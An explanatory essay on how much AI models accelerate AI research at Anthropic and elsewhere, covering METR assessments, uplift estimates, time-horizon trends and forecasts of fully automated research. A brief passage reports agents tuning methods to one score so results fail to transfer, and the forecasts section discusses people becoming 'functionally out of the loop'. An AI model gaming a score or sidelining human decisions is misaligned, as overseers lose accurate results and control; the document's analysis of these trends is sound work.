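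A level describes who makes the decisions, not how good the decisions are. A Level 5 system that redesigns its own process badly might speed up a laboratory less than a very fast Level 1 system. Even at Level 5, people can set the objectives, protect the tests, control access to resources and veto a release.

AI companies define their thresholds for automated AI research by results. According to The Rundown AI, one of OpenAI's indicators is sustained progress across model generations in a fifth of the time equivalent work took in 2024. Anthropic's threshold is the ability to replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or a sharp acceleration through automated research. Google DeepMind asks whether AI could fully automate a team that works on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model "remains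 far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers".

### Choosing the next step

To test judgment directly, Anthropic picked 129 moments from early 2026 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, in which a researcher made a poor decision that temporarily took the work off course. According to Gaugr's summary of the experiment, models saw only the work up to that moment and had to propose the next step. A judge compared each proposal with what the researcher had done. The judge rated the model's proposal better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and 64% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

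Anthropic chose moments at which the researchers had gone wrong, so this doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than they do. Suppose two equally good researchers each make a poor choice at one moment in ten, at random. If we collect only the first researcher's poor choices, the second will look better in about 90% of them. In practice the second researcher's score would be lower, because a misleading result can fool both people in the same way. Showing the same 129 moments to other researchers would give a fair baseline. Including moments at which the original choice was good would also help show how often the models would have replaced it with a worse one.

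The comparison between the two models is more informative, because both were tested on the same moments. Mythos Preview did better than the researcher in about 83 of them, and Opus 4.5 did better in about 66. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the models only had to continue a project that somebody else had chosen, which takes a narrower skill than choosing the project.

### Solving a problem that people had chosen

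In another experiment, Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: can a weaker model reliably supervise a stronger one? The question matters because people may one day have to supervise models that are more capable than they are. The score was the share of a gap recovered, where the gap runs from a baseline result to the best result anyone could expect:

share recovered = (result − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

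Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling in about a week. The agents recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. If the baseline were 60% correct answers and the ceiling 80%, the humans' result would be 64.6% and the agents' 79.4%.

The agents designed all their experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, which gave the agents a number to improve. The agents also had about ten times as many working hours as two people have in a week, though a laboratory can buy those hours more easily than it can hire ten times as many researchers.

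The gain did not carry over to models at production scale. An agent that tries many methods against one score may find a method that suits that particular test. A researcher with good judgment would ask early whether a method was likely to work on larger models, and might accept a lower score to get one that was. It is unclear whether the two researchers' methods would have transferred any better.

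### METR's judgment tasks

METR has tried to measure judgment that can't be scored automatically. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that models are rapidly improving at skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure.

In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged the designs. This is close to real work on a successor, because a developer who relies on a bad evaluation will improve the wrong thing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. It also describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below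 the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true if a design can meet a minimum standard without being one METR would want to use. On that reading, models have improved a lot, but not yet enough to save METR any work.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task probably used material like LMCA, the collection of human-rated conceptual arguments in METR's September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). This skill matters for building a language model because researchers often have to decide whether an argument is sound before there is any experiment to settle it, for example when they choose which of ten ideas deserves a costly training run. But the test's answer key consists of human opinions, so a model that disagreed with the raters for good reasons would lose marks.

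In METR's June tests (METR, 2026), Claude Mythos 5 solved some software problems that no public model had solved in METR's tests before. But on an open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that models do far worse on real research work than benchmarks suggest.

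In the summer of 2026, researchers also tested agents on whole projects. They gave the agents the questions behind papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet published. The agents had to design experiments, run them and interpret the results, and each paper's researchers graded the work. Salvaggio reports that the agents handled the engineering but failed at nearly everything else. They used feedback poorly and kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed.

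The graders knew one good way to answer each question, their own, and may have marked down other approaches. They had also picked questions that suited their skills, and people rarely submit papers about failed projects. These advantages could explain part of why the agents did poorly, but not why they tended to persist with a failed approach.

### Does a model need good judgment to speed up research?

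Anthropic argues that AI doesn't need to match people's judgment to change the pace of research. According to the summary of its argument in the newsletter issue *6/4*, models that automate most of the research and engineering would let people concentrate on the rest and get much more done. Anthropic accepts that models are still clearly worse than people at choosing which problems to pursue. But it expects them to improve at this too, as they did at other things that once seemed out of reach, such as explaining why a joke is funny.

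To see how far the first part of this case goes, suppose a project takes 100 days, with 70 spent writing and fixing code, 20 waiting on experiments and 10 deciding what to do.

| Who does what | Coding | Experiments | Decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 70 | 20 | 10 | 100 days |
| Models code instantly, people decide | 0 | 20 | 10 | 30 days |
| Models also decide instantly, and as well as people | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 days |
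| Models also decide instantly, but need twice as many experiments | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 days |

Automating only the code makes the project more than three times as fast. Letting the model make the decisions helps only if it makes them well, because every bad choice uses up chip time. However good the model is, the project takes at least 20 days unless somebody shortens the experiments or buys more hardware.

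Salvaggio doubts that the second part of Anthropic's case follows from progress in coding. Much of that progress comes from training in which a model attempts a problem, a computer checks the answer, and the training reinforces whatever led to a correct one. Code and mathematics suit this method because a computer can check them. It can't check whether a research question is worth asking, so progress in coding is weak evidence that models are getting better at choosing what to research. Salvaggio adds that many copies of one model tend to settle on the same ideas. If they had only their own output to work from, they could create a feedback loop, like a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker and turns any sound into a howl.

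*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that systems improve themselves most where their results can be checked most reliably, as with a proof checker, and least where a model judges its own work. In nearly all of the papers, people still audit the results. The survey divides the choice of direction into two problems. One is judging whether an answer is good, which better checks could help with. The other is deciding which questions deserve an answer, which no check addresses. For example, a proof checker could confirm the result for the faster Fourier transform, but people had already been asking the question for decades.

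The best reply to Salvaggio is that the microphone comparison applies to a system that receives only its own output, whereas a laboratory can keep adding information from outside. A training run can show that an idea fails even when every copy of the model predicted it would work, and researchers can choose the questions while agents do the rest. This is a strong reply to the claim that self-improvement must break down into noise, but a weaker defence of full automation, because it relies on people to choose the questions, which models have yet to show they can do.

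Judgment may also be more trainable than the objection implies. The 129 research moments came with a record of what happened next, and a company that saves its research sessions could collect many more and use them to train models to recognise decisions that wasted time. Models would learn small choices from these records more easily than large ones, because a mistaken experiment is apparent within hours, while a line of research can take months or years to prove worthwhile. Until models can make those larger choices well, a person would still have to decide what the successor in Good's argument should try next.

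## How much do present models speed up the building of the next ones?

Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as they had before, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 times or 3 times. It guesses that AI caused most of the increase, but the public can't check most of its evidence. Anthropic's engineers now merge eight times as much code as in 2024, but research has sped up much less, because code is only part of the work and some of the new code is worth little.

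### Anthropic's figures for spring 2026

Anthropic gives four figures for how much its Claude models contribute to the company's own work:

| Measure | Earlier | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | More than 80% in May |
| Code merged per engineer per day | The 2024 level | Eight times that level |
| Success on the most open-ended tasks | About 26%, six months before | 76% in May |
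| Speed-up of a small training program | About 3 times, in May 2025 | About 52 times, in April |

Anthropic's leaders estimate that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code, including scripts and experimental code that never reach the shared codebase. Google estimated that AI wrote more than a quarter of its new code, but that figure dates from October 2024 and Google may have counted differently.

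The figures for merged code seem slightly inconsistent. If an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and merges 800 now, and Claude writes 80% of them, the remaining 160 lines still exceed the 2024 total. Engineers are unlikely to be typing more than they used to. Anthropic explains that its method misses some of Claude's code, and that other programs generate some of the rest automatically.

The success rates come from a Claude model, which counted a session as a success if the coding agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. The tasks came from everyday work, so the rates also depend on which tasks engineers chose to give the agent. In one open-ended case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and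 Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days.

Only the speed test has a fixed task and a human baseline. Each new model has to make the same small training program run as fast as possible. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold speedup as a speedup of real training, because the result depends on how much the starting program can be improved. Specialists have presumably already fixed most of the easy inefficiencies in the code that trains a frontier model.

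In September Anthropic added a broader measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how it works. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research and engineering tasks from its work records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how much AI contributed to each category, and a separate Claude model rated the result on a scale from no AI to full autonomy. By August Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, but it did none of the work with full autonomy.

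If the 26% of the work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. The real speedup could be larger, because Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, or smaller, because people still have to supervise what Claude leads.

### From code to researcher uplift

Researcher uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they achieve with it. With an uplift of 3, researchers do three days' work in one. This is worth more than tripling the number of researchers, because people in large teams slow each other down. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used a standard model from economics to estimate Anthropic's uplift from its code output.

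The model treats research as the product of two ingredients, code and everything else, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. Its simplest form is called a Cobb-Douglas production function:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent on code before AI, which Kwa sets at one half. If AI multiplies the code by 8 and leaves the other work unchanged, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83. Each doubling of the code raises output by only 41%, because the amount of planning and interpretation stays the same.

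The result depends heavily on β, the share of research time spent on code. The uplift would be 8^0.3 = 1.87 if β were 0.3, and 8^0.7 = 4.29 if it were 0.7. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, and he says a more thorough analysis should vary it.

Cobb-Douglas also makes an assumption about how easily code can replace other work. The general version of the model represents this with a number, σ, and Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ = 1. At σ = 0, more code is useless without more of the other work, and vice versa. When σ is high, one can replace the other. For example, a researcher who can't decide between two methods could program and test both instead of thinking for longer.

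Code output, M, depends on how fast researchers write code and how much time they spend on it. If AI makes coding g times as fast per hour, M will be higher than g if researchers now spend more of their time on code, and lower if they spend less. Kwa assumes that they divide their time in the way that produces the most research. The uplift, U, and the code output are then:

U = (β × g^(σ−1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ−1))

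M = g^σ × U^(1−σ)

With σ = 2 and β = 0.5, for example, U is (g + 1) / 2 and M is g² / U. For M to be 8, g has to be 4.83, which makes the uplift 2.91. The table shows Kwa's results for other values of σ, all with eight times the code:

| σ | Coding speed per hour, g | Share of time now spent on code | Uplift, U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
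| 1 | 8.0 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with σ, although the coding speedup ranges from 4 to 114 times. When σ is low, researchers get their code almost instantly but have little use for more of it, so they spend the time they save on other work. When σ is high, coding speeds up much less, but researchers spend nearly all their time on it. This stability is partly luck, because the uplift varies least when code output has risen by a factor of about 7.4 (e²), and Anthropic's figure is close to that.

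At σ = 0, researchers could not produce eight times as much code, however fast coding became. Suppose each experiment takes an hour of coding and an hour of other work, so a researcher completes five in a ten-hour day. If coding took no time, the researcher could complete ten, which would need twice as much code. No experiment would use any code beyond that, so M can't exceed 2.

Kwa concludes that code must be able to replace other work to some extent, which follows only if researchers write code because it helps their research. The eightfold increase in code could also mean that people now write more than they need because it takes so little effort. Kwa acknowledges this possibility and adds that writing code with AI is often more fun than writing code used to be.

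### How much of the new code counts?

Anthropic says that eight times the code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One reason is that models may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's trial of AI tools in early 2025, ten developers completed some tasks with AI and some without. Kwa roughly estimates from their data that they used 1.83 times as many lines with AI (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). If Anthropic's code now uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, the real increase is 8 / 1.83 = 4.4 times, and the uplift falls to √4.4 = 2.1.

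AI may also speed up routine coding much more than important coding. In Kwa's version of the model for this case, if researchers used to split their coding time equally between the two, AI speeds up routine coding by a factor of 22.6 and important coding by a factor of only 2.8, for an uplift of 2.49. Other plausible splits give uplifts of 2.33 to 2.66, or 1.84 to 2.08 if the code is also 1.83 times as wordy.

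Kwa doubts that wordiness accounts for most of the increase. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when models already wrote most of it. It rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after, and the newer models don't seem to be much wordier than the ones they replaced. Even if everything up to 2.5 times were padding, the remaining increase would be 3.2-fold, which gives an uplift of √3.2 ≈ 1.8.

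Low-value code is harder to dismiss. Kwa's colleagues have used AI to write code they would not have written by hand, including code to diagram how the tasks in a project depend on one another and to redo a project's whole statistical method for a single check. Anthropic similarly describes its staff using Claude to build exploratory tools and do clean-up work that they had long put off.

Nate Rush, who worked with METR on its studies of developers, thinks Kwa relies too much on one measure. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the increase in real code is closer to 2.5 times, which no longer supports an uplift above 2. The simple model would then give an uplift of √2.5, or about 1.6.

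Kwa replies that only very large effects of this kind could bring the uplift below 2, and gives 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. The model also leaves out AI's help with work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Still, Rush's figures are not extreme, since a wordiness of 1.5 is below the trial's central estimate and nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of the code is useful. The spring figures are therefore compatible with an uplift from coding of about 1.5 to 3.

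### Faster researchers need computing power too

To allow for the limited supply of chips for experiments, Kwa uses a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of research = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

With computing power held fixed, an uplift of 2.83 makes research as a whole 2.83^0.55 = 1.77 times as fast. The same formula gives lower results for the more cautious readings of the code figures:

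| Assumption about the new code | Increase in useful code | Researcher uplift | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it counts | 8 times | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| It is 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4 times | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Rush's estimate | 2.5 times | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The uplift would have to be about 3.5 to double the speed of research without more computing power. In April Anthropic said that AI's effect was "well short of" doubling the pace of its progress, while Kwa puts the uplift for the same spring above 2. These claims can both be true because uplift and the pace of progress are different quantities.

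### What researchers believe and what experiments find

The simplest way to estimate how much models help researchers is to ask them. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

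Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the gain was much lower than that. Its low-confidence guess is 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone, and it suggests that employees who had thought carefully about the question would put the gain closer to 1.5x than to 4x. METR (2026) had already criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

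METR's early-2025 trial is the best-known reason to doubt such answers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers in the trial took about 20% longer to complete tasks when they used AI. According to Kwa, the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

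They therefore overestimated AI's benefit by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their estimate of 4 would fall to 2.7, close to Kwa's central estimate. But there is no good reason to expect different people, with newer models and more practice, to make exactly the same error.

The slowdown is weak evidence about present models, and METR has had trouble repeating the measurement. It began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Becker and colleagues now consider the data unreliable, mainly because many developers refused to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI. Suppose AI makes half of all developers 3 times as fast and the other half 1.2 times as fast. If everyone in the faster group stays away, the trial will measure only a 1.2-times speed-up.

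METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. It could not reliably measure the time spent on a task when a developer ran several agents at once.

A newer study design avoids the refusals by giving every participant AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model (training it further) run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

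This is the advantage of one model over another, not over working without AI. If Opus 4.6 already made people 1.5 times as fast at this task, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast (1.5 × 1.8) as they would be without AI. The pilot counted only the hours people spent actively working, so the projects may have taken longer from start to finish. The task also suits models unusually well because every change can be checked with a timer, so Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.6 might be smaller on work that is harder to check.

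### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Another approach is to measure how fast the models themselves improve. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people studying this at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

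The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty, because other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4. METR suggests that gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

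The estimate also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no lasting change in the rate of progress. The internal models, which outsiders cannot test, don't fit that pattern, and adding the recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

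The index shows that progress sped up but not why. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speedup. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

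METR thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One possible cause is reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to these models. People can invent a better training method without help from AI, and progress will speed up for a while as developers exploit it. Distinguishing this from AI speeding up research requires looking inside a company at how researchers made each improvement.

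METR saw Anthropic's internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid revealing information that could help other developers. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and disclose the redactions. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's conclusion deserves more weight than Anthropic's own statements because METR is independent and saw the data, but the 80% is still a judgment that nobody else can check.

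Lorica notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks as well.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises as two conditions. Progress must be at least twice as fast as the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause.

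In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

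METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in its stock-market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has.

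A threshold of exactly 2 is hard to apply when estimates are this uncertain. A measured pace of 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, is compatible with a true pace above or below 2. The result also depends on whether the whole acceleration counts once AI is a plausible cause, or only the part that AI produced. If AI caused 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72.

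### How much faster would researchers have to be?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, Cotra argues, it must have sped up researchers by far more than a factor of 2. The argument has three steps:

- Models improve through better methods and through more training computation. If only the methods improve faster, they have to do so about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times.
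- Finding better methods takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power grows no faster than before, the uplift has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or 4 to 9.
- Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the new pace, the uplift has to keep growing, and Cotra guesses that it is now about 10.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their uplift at about 12. Estimates of this kind were badly wrong in METR's first trial, so this one may not be good confirmation.

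An uplift of 10 is also far above Kwa's estimate of 2.5. Timing could explain part of the difference, since Kwa's data come from the spring and METR's run to October. But in Kwa's simple model, faster coding alone would produce an uplift of 10 only if it yielded 100 times as much useful code, so AI would almost certainly have to speed up other work as well. Twenty times the code and five times the other work would be enough, because √20 × √5 = 10.

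In the spring, Anthropic tested models on 129 research decisions where the researcher's next step had been poor and 127 where it had been strong. In the strong cases, the judge preferred the models' suggestions to the researchers' own only about 20% of the time.

The required uplift is much smaller if one starts from METR's lower estimates and credits AI with only 80% of the acceleration. The next table applies the first two of Cotra's steps to three starting points:

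| Overall pace of progress | Share of the increase due to AI | Speed-up in finding better methods | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 times | All | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 |
| 1.9 times | 80% | 2.1 to 2.4 times | 4.3 to 6 |
| 1.4 times | 80% | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 2.2 to 2.7 |

Allowing for ideas becoming harder to find would raise all three ranges. Even so, the estimate of 1.4 times, which includes all developers' models, is consistent with Kwa's figure of 2.5 even if AI sped up only coding. If the pace was 1.9 times, the simple model implies that Anthropic's researchers were producing roughly 20 to 35 times as much useful code as before AI, or that AI was already speeding up much of the rest of their research.

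## When do forecasters expect a model to build its successor without people?

Forecasts of when AI will take over AI research run from 2027 to 2040 and beyond. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects a system in 2027 that could replace the best human researchers, provided nobody deliberately slows development. The researcher Ege Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Part of the gap comes from disagreement about how far progress on verifiable tasks carries over to the rest of research. The rest comes from differences in what is being forecast, and hardly any of the forecasts are about a model that builds a better successor with no human decisions.

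### Four different events

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. A model can write all the code while people still decide what to build. Anthropic's leaders now say Claude writes at least 90% of the company's code, but in August 2026 Claude led only about 26% of the company's research and engineering work.

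The AI Futures Project, best known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses more demanding milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a Superhuman AI Researcher. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds a milestone closer to a model building its successor without people.

| Event | Wording | Forecast |
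|---|---|---|
| Models write nearly all the code | AI writes 90% of code, then essentially all of it | Amodei, March 2025: within six months, then within twelve |
| A model matches the best programmers | A company "would rather lay off all of their human software engineers" than give up AI for coding | Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, April 2026: median of mid-2028 |
| A model matches the best researchers | A company would rather rely solely on AI researchers than have the world's best human team without AI | AI Futures Project, November 2026: 2027 |
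| A model builds a better successor with no human decisions | AI has taken over AI research and people are "functionally out of the loop" | Mowshowitz gives no separate date |

The definitions in the second and third rows compare AI alone with people alone. Suppose the best human team produces 100 units of research a month without AI, the AI produces 110 without people, and together they produce 300. The company has a Superhuman AI Researcher, because it would rather lose the people than the AI. But it would still keep the people, since without them it would lose almost two-thirds of its output, and they might still make the most important decisions. People stop being involved only when they add almost nothing, which could happen soon after this milestone or years later.

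### How METR measures a time horizon

Many forecasts rely on the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

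- METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or security to attempt most of the tasks, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Times of 2 and 8 hours, for example, average to 4.
- An agent running the model attempts each task six times.
- METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length, and reads off the length at which that chance is 50%.

The curve can be written as:

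chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is 1/2. If h is 27 hours and k is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 6.75 hours, but reaches 99% only on tasks of about 16 minutes. A model with a long horizon can therefore still fail occasionally on short tasks.

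The horizon measures task difficulty, and agents usually finish several times faster than the person did. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks at that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

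The professionals averaged about five years' experience but had not seen the projects before. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might finish the task much sooner.

On November 20, 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025, the longest was about an hour. The new figures come from a harder set of tasks with checkable answers. METR had warned in May that results from its old set were unreliable above 16 hours. Most of the human times for long tasks were also estimates. As of January, METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

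### What happens if the trend continues

If the horizon starts at 27 hours and doubles every d months, the time it takes to reach a longer horizon, H, is:

months = d × log₂(H / 27)

A working month is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings away. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 6.2 doublings.

| Horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | 9.5 months (September 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
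| One working year | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |

METR found a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025 as a whole, but the pace had picked up by the end of that period. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

The forecast dates depend more on the growth rate than on the starting horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would shift each date in the faster column by only about four months, whereas switching to the slower growth rate delays the working-year horizon by 21 months.

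If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and METR would be underestimating both the latest horizons and how fast they have grown. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

The growth rate may also keep changing. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, the horizon reaches a working year in about 17 months instead of 22. It would then become infinite after 36 months, because the doubling times add up to 3.6 / (1 − 0.9). If each doubling takes 10% longer, the horizon reaches a working year in about 29 months. A few months of data aren't enough to tell these cases apart.

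METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped that assumption and re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for models. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, METR's assumption was fairly accurate. Present models' horizons are already far beyond 30 minutes, but if there is another range where longer tasks are hardly any harder, the dates in the table would move forward.

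Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a reason to think AI agents might be able to handle very long projects. A team can often divide a month-long project into pieces that take days, although people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on the last. If every long project were a set of shorter ones, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could together make progress on projects of any size, with some agents planning and assigning the work and others doing it.

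Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project they are working on. Dividing a six-month project into pieces that don't need such understanding might take two months. If "reliably" means 80% of the time, then on the same curve as before, an 80-hour horizon requires a 50% horizon of 320 hours, which is about 13 months away at the current pace.

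Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs." By August 2026, the group saw serious weaknesses in this approach. Even a correct extrapolation wouldn't show when an Automated Coder will arrive. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

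They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract 1 from the speedup, so that a speedup of 1, which means no benefit, counts as zero, and assume the remainder doubles at a steady rate. A speedup of 3 would become 5, then 9, then 17. This method doesn't require choosing a time horizon, but someone still has to decide what speedup is enough.

### From checkable tasks to building a model

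A 50% success rate is more useful when somebody can check the results. If a model has an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt, seven attempts give it a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer with a test can then pick out a correct answer, but without one has no easy way to tell which of the seven to trust.

A model is also less likely to complete a long project without a failure. If building a successor required ten unchecked decisions in a row, and the model made each one well half the time, it would get all ten right in about one project in a thousand. The odds are better in real projects, because people and experiments catch some of the bad decisions. How quickly they catch them is a large part of what a time horizon doesn't measure.

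METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do a professional's day of work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

Tests on real work give similar results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard it expects of its employees.

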